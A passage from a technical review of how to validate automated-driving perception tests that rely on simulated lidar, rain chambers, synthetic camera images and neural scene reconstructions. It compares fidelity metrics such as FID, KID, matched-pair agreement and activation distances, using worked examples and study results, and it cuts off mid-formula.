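Degenstein and colleagues compared three versions of a simulated lidar with a real one. A person and a vehicle moved away from a parked car at walking pace, once in reality and once in simulation for each version. The real sensor has 128 beams, 104 of them in a band of about 10° around the horizon. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, spaces beams evenly, so the researchers had to change its source code to use the real angles.

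| Simulated lidar | Score for pedestrian | Score for vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet values: 128 beams, evenly spaced over 40° | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 104 beams, evenly spaced over the central band | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| 128 beams at the real sensor's angles | 0.559 | 0.709 |

Geometry explains much of the first row. A person 1.75 m tall at 22 m spans about 4.5° vertically. The real sensor puts around 45 beams on them, while one with evenly spaced beams puts about 14. A developer who copies the datasheet into the simulator would test the detector on far too few points at this distance, which is likely to cause false alarms. Very close to the car, the evenly spaced beams produce too many points.

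Even the best version scores 0.559 for the pedestrian, so its point counts are wrong by 44% on average. Part of that error may come from differences between the real person and the simulated one. The score also weights every metre of distance equally, which may be why the second version almost ties with the third for the pedestrian despite the second version's poor coverage close to the car. For the braking test, a score calculated only up to about 40 m would be more informative. Degenstein and colleagues used one run per case and describe the method as an early check for gross mismatches. They say that whether a score is good enough depends on tests of the task itself.

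### Running a detector on simulated and real data

In a task-level test, engineers run the same detector on real data and on simulated versions of the same scenes, then compare what it finds. In *Multi-level and Metrics Evaluation Approach for Data-Driven Based Sensor Models*, Li calls this indirect evaluation because it focuses more on the perception system's performance than on the sensor model's realism.

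LiDARsim is the best-documented example. Manivasagam and colleagues built virtual streets and more than 25,000 objects from lidar recordings, cast rays into the scenes, and trained a neural network to predict which returns a real sensor would lose. They then trained a vehicle detector on 100,000 real lidar scans and tested it on both real scans and LiDARsim's copies of them. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least a set share of their combined area. Average precision summarises missed and false detections in a score of up to 100.

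| Measure | 50% overlap | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision on real scans | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| Average precision on simulated scans | 90.2 | 77.9 |
| Vehicles found in both or missed in both | 94.7% | 86.5% |

At the stricter overlap threshold, average precision differs by only 2.7 points between simulated and real data, but the detector's result changes for 13.5% of the vehicles. The simulated score is also higher, so it could give false confidence in the detector. A developer who needs to know whether the car detects a particular pedestrian in time should first check how well individual results agree.

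The team also examined which parts of the simulator mattered by training detectors on simulated scans and testing them on real ones, at the stricter overlap. Average precision was 69.2 when every ray returned a point and 69.4 when they removed a random 10% of the points. It rose to 71.6 when the neural network chose which points to remove, and to 72.3 when they removed exactly those that the real sensor had lost. The gain therefore came from removing the right points, not just the right number. The detector trained on real scans reached 75.2, so lost returns explain only part of the gap between simulated and real training data. Replacing the recorded vehicles with 140 computer-designed ones lowered the result from 71.6 to 65.9. These are effects on training a detector, and they may be larger or smaller when engineers test one.

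The results are of limited use for the pedestrian test because LiDARsim's recorded objects were vehicles and other rigid things, and Manivasagam and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists for future work. They did place animals on the simulated roads, where the software they tested detected a goose but mistook a rhinoceros for a car. They report that the goose result closely matched the result on real data, but they show the rhinoceros only in simulation. According to Degenstein and colleagues, a later paired study by Manivasagam's group examined effects on detection, motion forecasting and planning. It found that realism depends on many factors, including beam calibration, object shapes, motion blur, lost returns and spurious points.

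Radar has fewer results of this kind. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) describes a method for generating radar data from scenes recorded by other sensors. Perception models trained only on real radar data performed stably on the simulated data. The simulated data were closer to real radar when they came from lidar scenes (35.8) than from camera scenes (47.1), as measured by a statistical distance between sets of images. Neither distance measures how many pedestrians a radar detector would miss.

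A task-level result holds only for the detector tested. A detector that ignores intensity will perform equally well on simulated data with the wrong intensities, but a retrained version that uses intensity may not. Rosenberger and colleagues report that object tracking is mostly insensitive to noise in the point cloud but very sensitive to the length and width of vehicle outlines. Engineers can use such findings to set limits for component-level checks.

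### Rain in weather chambers

Rain scatters and absorbs laser light, blurs camera images and leaves drops on lenses. Radar is generally less affected, though rain still causes clutter and weakens its signal. Because engineers can't schedule real rain, they also test physical sensors under sprinklers in weather chambers or on outdoor test fields. The rain in these tests is simulated, so its intensity needs validating too.

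*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two European facilities, the outdoor rain system at CARISSMA in Germany and the PAVIN chamber in France. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Facility | Set intensity (mm/h) | Measured intensity (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
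| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

If a car's ODD allows rain up to 25 mm/h, a pass at CARISSMA's 25 mm/h setting is evidence only for rain up to about 17 mm/h. Engineers can carry the same error into a virtual rain model if they tune it to chamber recordings and assume the labelled rain rate is correct.

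Rainfall intensity is also an incomplete description of rain. Xia and colleagues review lidar tests in artificial rain that contradict one another. In one, the number of points on a target fell as the rain got heavier but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, the highest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, and therefore of drop sizes. In another, the returns got weaker between 20 and 40 mm/h, but their number hardly changed.

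The framework by Xia and colleagues replaces the set intensity with an estimate of the real rain that a sensor's path through the spray best represents. They measured the intensity and the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, under a setting the facility calls drizzle. They compared each point with real rain of similar intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from a year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. The comparison gives a realism score between 0 and 1, which falls if the spray contains drops that real rain lacks. In real rain, larger drops fall faster, but the spray contained many small, slow ones. The equivalent rainfall of a path is a weighted average:

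equivalent rainfall = Σ (wᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ is its realism score. The paths run lengthwise at different positions across the lane. The uncertainty grows with the variation along the path, with poor realism, and with a mismatch in the lidar's response. To measure that response, the team placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar and compared the number and strength of the returns with those in RainSense, a set of 728 recordings from real rain that includes the same type of lidar and dummy.

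| Path | Average rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| VI (between IV and V) | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |

One setting produced average rain intensities from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h within the width of a lane. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar returned many more points from the dummy than in real rain of the same intensity, so its uncertainty more than doubled. Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, which balance the criteria best.

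A simple measure of how evenly the rain falls picks the same two paths, so there is no evidence yet that the framework leads to better choices. The narrow ±0.31 band for path IV describes the uncertainty of an average, while the intensity along the path varied by about 1.9 mm/h (one standard deviation). Nine independent measurements with that spread would give an uncertainty of about 0.6 before any correction. Xia and colleagues calculated 0.18, presumably because they interpolated more points between the measured ones. The reference rain comes from one city and stops at 20 mm/h, which leaves out the heavy settings at which chambers deviate most in absolute terms. Because the lidar comparison helps to determine the uncertainty, it can't also independently prove that the method works, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge.

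### When the sensor model is too slow

A detailed sensor model needs a lot of computing power, and a simulator that runs slower than the real system introduces errors. TIGARS, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, published its technical notes in 2020. It tested a golf cart that compared distances from cameras and lidar. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, in *2.7 Using simulation*, report that the lidar simulation was too slow at full fidelity. The team simulated only the front sector, 15° to each side, to keep the execution time close to that of the real system. They justified this by saying that it did not affect their test cases.

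The justification depends on the scenario. At 22 m, the sector covers almost 6 m to each side, enough for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. A cyclist 10 m ahead and 4 m to the side is outside it, so a developer who reuses the set-up for a crossing cyclist has to notice that the justification no longer applies.

Even with the smaller sector, the simulator processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and the delay accumulated. After 20 seconds, the data were a second old, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 m in that time. The length of the processing cycle also changed from test to test, so the results were not repeatable. This undermines comparisons of software versions, because the team could not assume that the software was the only difference between two runs.

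Ryan and colleagues tried to synchronise the lidar and camera data with the slowest input, but the overall lag remained. They concluded that only strict real-time execution would have solved the problem, but this was impractical with off-the-shelf software. Some simulators avoid the lag by pausing simulated time until every component finishes its calculation. Such runs are easier to repeat, but they leave the real computer's delay out of the test, so engineers have to measure it separately and add it to the simulation.

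## Measuring the gap between synthetic and real images

Manivasagam and colleagues ran a detector on real and simulated lidar scans. Its average precision was almost the same on both, but its result changed for about one vehicle in seven. Developers who test camera networks on synthetic images face the same problem. They use these images because real recordings of pedestrians at dusk or in heavy rain are scarce, while synthetic ones can be generated in any number. The open-loop test gives a miss rate, which can count as safety evidence only if the developer shows that the network would perform similarly on real images of the same scenes.

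Researchers measure the domain gap in four main ways. They compare the distributions of image features, a network's average performance, its results on matched pairs of images, and its activations, which are the numbers its artificial neurons compute for an image.

### Distance between feature distributions

The most popular distance between two sets of images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Engineers pass every image through Inception, a network that other researchers trained to classify everyday photographs, and record the 2,048 activations of its deepest feature layer. They then calculate the mean and covariance of these features for each set and combine them:

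FID = |μ_real − μ_syn|² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½ )

Here μ is the mean of the features, Σ their covariance matrix, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the means of the two sets differ, and the second when their features vary or correlate differently. If the features in both sets follow Gaussian distributions, FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between those distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

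*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, lists three conditions for using FID: roughly Gaussian features, identical processing of the real and synthetic images, and enough images for stable estimates. If the real images are compressed and the synthetic ones are not, part of the score measures the compression. The features' covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than a thousand images can determine. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) stabilises the calculation by cutting each synthetic image into six overlapping patches, which adds samples but no new scenes.

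The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) does not assume Gaussian features:

KID = average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)

The function k scores how similar two images' features are, r and r′ are different real images, and s and s′ are different synthetic ones. If the two sets are alike, images are as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own, so KID is close to zero. According to *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026), researchers generally consider KID more reliable than FID when they have few images.

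FID and KID can both miss rare cases. Suppose one feature rises with the darkness of a pedestrian's clothing. In the synthetic set, the feature is 9 in half the images and 11 in the other half. In the real set, it is 10 in 98% of images, 3 in 1% and 17 in 1%. Both sets have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 1, so FID for this feature alone is almost zero. KID with its usual cubic kernel is also close to zero, because both distributions are symmetrical. Yet the synthetic set has no pedestrians in the darkest clothing, whom a detector may well miss.

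A pedestrian 22 m away also fills only about 0.2% of a typical KITTI image, so removing the person may hardly change the features. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) similarly argues that, for training data, one global distance overlooks the number, size and class of objects in an image. It proposes comparing images within groups defined by their metadata and adding a penalty for differences in composition. A developer could adapt this to test data by comparing dusk images only with dusk images.

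Inception's training causes further problems. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can disagree with human judgements of quality and can mislead when the images differ greatly from the everyday photographs Inception learned from. *Metric Hub* therefore recommends FID for relative comparisons and warns that it is not an absolute measure of quality. A developer can use FID to choose between two renderers, but has no basis for a rule such as "FID below 20" in a safety case. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 18 of the 235 studies in their mapping used FID, KID or the video version of FID, which is also used to score world models.

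### Difference in average performance

Engineers can instead run the system under test on both sets and compare its scores:

performance gap = |score on real images − score on synthetic images|

The gap is measured using the network that will drive the car, so a difference in appearance matters only if it changes the network's score. To interpret the gap, engineers need to know how much the score varies between sets of real images. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compares real images with other real images to get this baseline for a network that detects traffic cones. If scores on two real sets from different days differ by 2 points, a 2-point gap between real and synthetic images may not be caused by the renderer.

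Showing that the gap is small also takes many images. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in a real set and in a separate synthetic set, with 1,000 pedestrians in each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about ±1.9 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 3,650 pedestrians in each set. Even with unlimited synthetic pedestrians, it takes about 1,825 real ones, as many as measuring the real miss rate directly with the same precision. The comparison therefore saves no real images in the conditions where engineers make it. It can save them in conditions with few real images, such as rain at dusk, only if the gap is equally small there, and the comparison provides no evidence of that.

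A developer who only needs to choose between detectors can check whether the same one performs best on synthetic and real images. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) applies this test to drone images. It notes that most synthetic drone data have been shown to be useful for training, which does not necessarily make them valid for testing. A realistic-looking synthetic set can still shift the scores, make the task easier or harder, or change which model scores best.

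### Agreement on matched pairs

Suppose the developer has photographs of 1,000 pedestrians and a synthetic copy of each, with the same position, pose and light. The detector finds 950 of them in the photographs and 950 in the copies, so the performance gap is zero. It misses 50 in each set, and the copies predict the real misses only to the extent that these are the same pedestrians.

| Pedestrians missed in both sets | Performance gap | Pairs with the same result | Share of real misses that the copies reveal |
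|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 or 3, as expected by chance | 0 | 90.5% | 5% |
| 31 | 0 | 96.2% | 62% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the synthetic test reveals none of the real misses, although average performance is identical. Overall agreement is still 90% because the detector finds most pedestrians in both sets. Improving the detector until it finds the 50 people it missed in the copies may not reduce its real misses at all.

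The top row can also hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose 100 of the pedestrians appear at dusk and 900 by day. The detector misses 45 people at dusk and 5 by day in the photographs, but 5 at dusk and 45 by day in the copies. Engineers relying on the synthetic set would expect the car to miss 5% of pedestrians on an evening route, but it would miss 45%. Splitting the images by light would reveal this, but only if someone thought to do it. Comparing matched pairs reveals the disagreement even if nobody suspects that light matters, and engineers can then look for what the pairs with different results have in common.

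The chance value in the table follows from the product rule for independent failures, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 2.5 pedestrians in 1,000. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used the same rule to examine whether separate networks fail on the same inputs. Even for their most diverse networks, the errors on simple image-classification tasks had a correlation of nearly 0.60. Correlated errors weaken a car's protection when it relies on one network to catch another's errors, but in a synthetic test the developer wants the real and synthetic misses to coincide. A correlation of 0.60 between them corresponds to the 31 shared misses in the table, so the test would still fail to reveal 19 of the 50 real misses.

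*Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) measures the gap by matching individual objects in paired real and synthetic images and comparing how a perception algorithm performs on them. Chen and Negrut used the metric to choose the most realistic way of generating images of lunar terrain for a rock detection task.

Pairing each synthetic image with a real photograph of the same scene has limitations. If the synthetic pedestrian stands half a metre from the real one's position, a difference in the detector's output may come from the position and not the rendering. A borderline detection can also change between two photographs taken a tenth of a second apart, so engineers need pairs of real photographs as a baseline. The main limitation is that the method needs a real photograph of every scene, and developers generate synthetic images mostly for scenes they cannot photograph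 safely, such as a child running in front of a moving car.

### Instance-level fidelity and calibrating the generator

Even where pairs of real and synthetic images exist, developers have to decide which differences matter. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four types of fidelity for a single synthetic image. Each type requires at least one real image of the same scenario to match the synthetic image in some respect.

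| Type of fidelity | What has to match | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Input value | The pixels, within a set distance | The two pictures are nearly identical |
| Latent feature | Activations in chosen layers, within a set distance | The network processes both pictures in a similar way |
| Output value | The network's output, within a set distance | Similar results for everyone in view, including a person 200 m away |
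| Safety-aware | The results for objects that matter for safety | The detector finds the person at 22 m in both pictures, or misses them in both |

A synthetic image whose pixels closely match a real one can still produce a different output, because a tiny change to an image can alter what a network detects. Cheng and colleagues prove that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network is robust to all changes up to a certain size and the pixel difference is no larger than that. Under safety-aware fidelity, a crude image of a person 200 m from a slow car is acceptable, since missing that person does no harm yet. A synthetic image also counts as a success if the detector misses someone in it whom it would also miss in reality.

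The definition can be too lenient because it requires only one matching real image. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the synthetic image but in only one of ten real photographs of the same scenario, that one photograph satisfies the definition. This did not affect the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because each synthetic image was paired with exactly one real image.

In one study, researchers selected 90 photographs from KITTI and made several synthetic versions of each. They restyled one set to look like images from the CARLA simulator. They used an image generator to make two other sets, one from the outlines in each photograph and one from its estimated depth. They then ran three publicly available detectors on the photographs and the synthetic versions, ignoring objects below a certain size as too distant to matter, and counted mismatches, meaning objects that a detector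 found in a photograph or its synthetic version but not in both.

They then calibrated the generators by adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the finished images. They tried five values for each, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original, for 125 combinations in total. The table shows the number of mismatches with the best and worst combinations.

| Synthetic images | FCOS detector | Faster R-CNN detector | SSD300 detector |
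|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA look | 105–123 | 215–244 | 105–130 |
| Drawn from outlines | 216–231 | 475–512 | 107–117 |
| Drawn from depth | 230–240 | 592–610 | 240–256 |

The best combination had between 3% and 19% fewer mismatches than the worst. Because the 125 combinations included the unadjusted images, the gain over making no adjustment can't be larger than that. The choice of generator mattered more. With Faster R-CNN, the depth images caused almost three times as many mismatches as the CARLA-style ones. The best settings also depended on the detector. For the CARLA-style images, FCOS worked best at the highest contrast and SSD300 at the lowest, so a generator calibrated for one detector may be wrong for the detector that replaces it.

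Even the best result, 105 mismatches in 90 images, averages more than one per image. Cheng and colleagues also chose and scored the settings on the same images, so the best of 125 combinations will look good partly by chance. They planned to use separate calibration and test images in later work. Object size is also a rough stand-in for danger, because a child who has fallen in the road nearby may look smaller than a distant lorry.

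The calibration gives both kinds of mismatch equal weight. Suppose one setting produces 50 objects that the detector misses only in the photographs and 60 that it misses only in the synthetic images, while another produces 80 and 20. The second has the lower total, 100 instead of 110, but creates more false confidence because 80 real misses don't show up in the synthetic images. For a safety test, a developer could give more weight to misses that occur only in the photographs, or limit their number.

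For a fourth set, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT describe each photograph and DALL-E 3 draw a picture from the description. They could not precisely control the number or position of vehicles, so they compared the detectors' miss rates for nearby objects instead of individual results. This comparison again has the weakness of averages.

### Similar activations and the argument for a driverless train

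Engineers can measure the gap by running the network under test on real and synthetic images and comparing the distributions of its activations in chosen layers. The comparison does not depend on how many objects the network finds and, unlike FID, uses the network's own features.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, make this comparison part of a safety argument for a driverless regional train. Their example covers one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They divide three concerns about the network into ten requirements, and two of these concern synthetic data:

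|mIoU(real) − mIoU(synthetic)| ≤ ε₁

Δ(A_real, A_synthetic) ≤ ε₂

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the marked and true track overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU is its average. A is the distribution of activations, Δ is a distance between distributions, and ε₁ and ε₂ are limits that AI, safety and railway experts set together. Schnitzer and colleagues include the activation requirement because comparing average performance depends heavily on which images engineers choose. In the safety case, meeting both requirements supports the claim that the network processes real and synthetic images alike, and that its synthetic test results are therefore relevant to the real railway.

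This argument supplies the equivalence claim that Bloomfield and colleagues require when a safety case replaces a real object with a simulated one. But both requirements can hold in the worst case of the pedestrian example, where the synthetic set predicts none of the real misses. Suppose photographs 1 to 50 produce the activations that lead to a miss, while among the synthetic copies numbers 51 to 100 do. The average performance is identical, and the two distributions can be too, because a distribution does not record which image produced which activation. To rule this out, engineers have to compare activations and results pair by pair.

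Activation distances are also hard to interpret. If a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its score reaches 0.50, a score of 0.52 on the synthetic image and 0.48 on the real one differ only slightly, but the detector misses the real pedestrian. The distance may also be large but harmless, because many neurons can respond to camera noise without affecting any detection. A limit on the overall distance is therefore weak evidence of safety unless engineers know how the distance relates to missed objects.

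Average IoU can similarly hide important errors. A network that misses a thin strip along both edges of the track can have the same IoU as one that misses the far end, which an obstacle detector may need to check first.

Schnitzer and colleagues present the case to illustrate a method. They give no values for the limits, report no measurements and state that they do not claim these metrics are sufficient. They add that the real and synthetic sets must be similar in other respects, such as the share of images with a given type of weather, and large enough for statistically significant results. They cite accidents as scenes for which real data are scarce, so engineers would have to measure both distances on ordinary scenes and assume that the similarity extends to accidents. The train's robustness tests raise the same issue because they imitate poor light by changing the brightness and contrast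 of real images.

### Translating synthetic images towards real ones

Developers can also try to reduce the gap with image-to-image translation, in which a network makes each simulated image look like a photograph. Many such networks are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested two in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs of simulated and real images, and its training penalises every pixel that differs from the real image. CycleGAN, which needs no pairs, learns one translation from simulated to real and another back, and its training penalises differences between the original image and the same image after both translations.

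The round trip does not check the intermediate image, which is the one the detector receives. If the first translation reduces a pedestrian to a faint pattern that the second can turn back into a person, the penalty stays small. Lambertenghi and Stocco list omitted and invented objects, colours that run into each other and wrong textures among the known faults of these networks. Developers have since begun using other generators too. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues counts 14 studies that use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, and 12 that use adversarial networks.

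Translation closes part of the gap when it corrects something that affected the network, such as unnaturally clean road texture. It hides the gap when it makes the images look more real, or brings the average score closer to the score on real images, but the detector's misses match those on real images no better than before. The table gives an invented example that uses the same 1,000 pedestrians throughout. The detector misses 50 of them in the photographs.

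| | Simulated images | The same images after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 900 | 950 |
| Performance gap to the photographs | 5 points | 0 |
| Real misses that the test reveals | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pedestrians missed only in the synthetic images | 60 | 40 |
| Pairs with the same result | 93% | 92% |

Translation removes the performance gap and hardly changes the overall agreement, but the number of real misses that the test fails to show rises from 10 to 40. This could happen if the translator learned from well-lit photographs and gives dim figures clear outlines. The untranslated images were too difficult on average, but the detector tended to miss the same pedestrians in them as in real images. Translation can also cause a false alarm if it blends a small pedestrian into a hedge while the label still says that someone is there, because the detector correctly reports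 no one and the test counts a miss.

### Testing whether the measurements predict failures

Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 image-quality metrics, including FID and KID, with the behaviour of the tested networks. For vehicle detection they used 1,064 pairs of KITTI photographs and their computer-generated replicas, and for lane keeping they used images from a small physical car and its simulator. They examined whether better scores went with smaller prediction errors and more similar confidence and attention, meaning the parts of the image that influenced the network. The metrics did not consistently agree with the networks' behaviour, and the better translation method depended on the task. A metric based on image content correlated more strongly with that behaviour after the researchers tuned it to each task, but a metric tuned this way may share the tested system's blind spots.

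*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a network bases its output on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic copy. A steering network might choose the same angle for both, but rely on the lane markings in the real image and on an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. The network could then fail on other real images even though its outputs match on this pair.

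For each image, they search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most form a map of the decisive evidence. They average the map over a coarse grid and calculate the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps:

evidence distance = (1/n) × Σ (M_real,i − M_syn,i)²

M is the value of the map in cell i, and n is the number of cells. A companion paper, *C-DFF* (2026), assigns the evidence to parts of the scene, such as road or sky, to show which parts gained or lost influence in the synthetic image.

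Safaei and colleagues applied the method to ten image generators and three networks, one each for steering, drivable area and lane lines. For all three networks, image similarity and output similarity correlated at most weakly and inconsistently with the evidence distance. The relationship was also weak in two scenes kept out of the generators' training. In a separate check, they built a case with a known difference in the evidence, and the method detected the difference while a comparison of outputs missed it. Using the evidence distance to tune the generators, however, showed no advantage.

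Safaei and colleagues show that a generator can score well on one measurement and badly on another, but they do not test whether a large evidence distance predicts a missed pedestrian. They call the method a diagnostic, not a safety certificate, and say that the search for decisive pixels is noisy and depends on its settings. They limit their numerical claims to the ten generators, three networks and one set of matched scenes.

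A developer with matched pairs of synthetic and real images can test how well each distance measure predicts a detector's misses. They could calculate the distance for half of the pairs, use it to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss in the remaining photographs, and count the correct predictions. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple rule based on the light and how far away the pedestrian is, since engineers can apply that rule without synthetic images.

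## Simulators learned from driving data

Developers can check a synthetic image against a photograph only if a camera was in the right place at the right time. This limits what they can show about learned simulators, which they mostly use to find out what would have happened if a recorded car had driven differently. For example, a human driver in a test car may have braked for a pedestrian, and the developer wants to know whether the automated car would have avoided the person by braking a moment later or by steering around them. The camera recorded neither drive, so the simulator has to produce the images, and there are no photographs to check them against.

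Learned simulators use either reconstruction methods, which rebuild the recorded street and render it from new positions, or world models, which generate new video in response to the car's actions.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for any point in a scene, seen from any direction. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight into the scene, queries the network at points along it and adds up the colours:

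pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ × (1 − e^(−σᵢδᵢ)) × cᵢ

Here cᵢ and σᵢ are the colour and density at point i, δᵢ is the distance to the next point, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past all the nearer points. A dense point hides whatever lies behind it. During training, software renders the scene from the recorded camera positions and adjusts the network until the renderings match the recorded images. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of blurred, semi-transparent ellipsoids, which the renderer projects onto the image and blends from front to back.

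Accuracy falls as the tested car leaves the recorded path, partly because some surfaces were never recorded. If the recorded car drove to the left of a van, its cameras did not record the van's right side, and the simulator needs an image of that side to test a car that passes on the right. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis and has built its own world model, reports that purely reconstructive methods break down visually in such cases.

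The second reason is that the recording may not determine an object's distance precisely. Suppose a reconstruction places a lamp post 25 m from the camera when it is really 22 m away. From the recorded position the post appears in the right place, because both points lie on the same line of sight, so the recorded images do not reveal the error. From a position 2 m to the side, the post appears 2 × (1 − 22/25) = 0.24 m out of place, about half the width of a person.

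Braking in the lane is easier to simulate than swerving because a car that brakes late still follows the recorded path. It will, however, be closer to a pedestrian at a given moment than the recorded car was.

### What recordings can check

The table compares the checks available for the two kinds of simulator.

| What engineers want to check | Reconstruction | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Images along the recorded path | Compare with recorded images that they left out of the training | Compare with the recorded video, although other continuations may be equally plausible |
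| Images away from the path | No matching image, unless a second car drove there | No matching image, unless a second car drove there |
| Motion of the tested car | A separate vehicle model, which they can validate on a track | Either a separate vehicle model or the world model itself |
| Reactions of other road users | The recording shows reactions only to what the recorded driver did | The same |

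A developer can fill part of the second row by recording the same street from two lanes, reconstructing it from one recording and comparing the reconstruction with the other recording. Traffic changes between the two drives, so this mainly checks buildings, road markings and parked vehicles.

### The measured gap on reconstructed scenes

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, ran three camera-based detectors on real images and on reconstructions of the same views. They made the reconstructions with NeuRAD, the NeRF method they considered the best available, using 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Each view lay between images that NeuRAD had trained on, the easiest case for the renderer. They also measured detection agreement by treating the detections on one set of images as the correct answers for the other, then swapping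 the two and averaging the scores.

| Detector | Average precision, real images | Average precision, rendered images | Relative drop | Detection agreement (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |

The drop was smaller for a score that also rates the position, size and speed of detected objects, so most of the gap came from objects that the detectors missed or falsely detected. The gap depends on the detector as well as the renderer. PETR and BEVFormer have almost the same average precision on real images but differ by 9 points on rendered ones, so a developer comparing them in simulation would see a large advantage that doesn't exist on real images by this measure.

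These results exclude night scenes and heavy rain, because in 2024 no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. NeuRAD also treats every road user as a rigid body, which suits cars better than walking pedestrians.

Lindström and colleagues then tried to close the gap by making the detectors more tolerant of rendering errors. They trained them further on real images that a network had altered to look like NeRF renderings. The relative drops fell to 23.9% for FCOS3D, 32.4% for PETR and 14.1% for BEVFormer, but PETR's average precision on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. A developer who uses this method also has to deploy the retrained detector.

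The retrained detectors were the most robust, so the team used them to test the effect of moving the simulated car sideways. They ran this test on a smaller set of scenes in which the shifted car would not end up inside another vehicle or a building.

| Detector after further training | Agreement on the recorded path | 1 m to the side | 2 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 61.6 | 42.6 | 39.7 |
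| PETR | 71.3 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| BEVFormer | 77.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 |

A full lane change moves a car more than 3 m, which is outside the tested range. The drop in agreement also combines the effect of worse images with the effect of an unusual viewpoint, from which the detector might behave differently even with a real camera.

Tests of a network that maps lane lines and road edges show how hard it is to tell rendering errors from weaknesses in the network. When researchers moved the simulated car 2 m to the left, so that it straddled the road edge, the network still placed the car inside the road. Its performance also fell sharply when they rotated the cameras, although the rotated images did not look noticeably worse. After further training that included rotated views, its average precision rose from 5.2 to 17.3 at a 90° rotation and from 26.6 to 27.5 on ordinary real images. Part of the drop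 was therefore a real weakness of the network, which a developer would have missed by blaming the renderer for all of it.

Of the image-quality measures the team compared, the Fréchet Inception Distance and a perceptual similarity score correlated most closely with BEVFormer's detection agreement. The team suggests using the Fréchet distance to judge how far a simulated car may stray from the recorded path, because it doesn't require a matching photograph. Lambertenghi and Stocco found no consistent relationship of this kind for other networks and translated images, so a developer would have to check whether it holds for each detector and renderer.

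### What later studies compared

Several later studies compared driving results instead of detections. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combined a small number of real drives with a larger number of simulated ones, which NVIDIA's neural reconstruction software had made from recordings, to estimate average performance on the road. Their method does not assume that the simulator is accurate. It uses drives that have both a real and a simulated result to measure how closely the two vary together, then uses the additional simulated drives to reduce the uncertainty of the real average:

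variance with simulation / variance without it = 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

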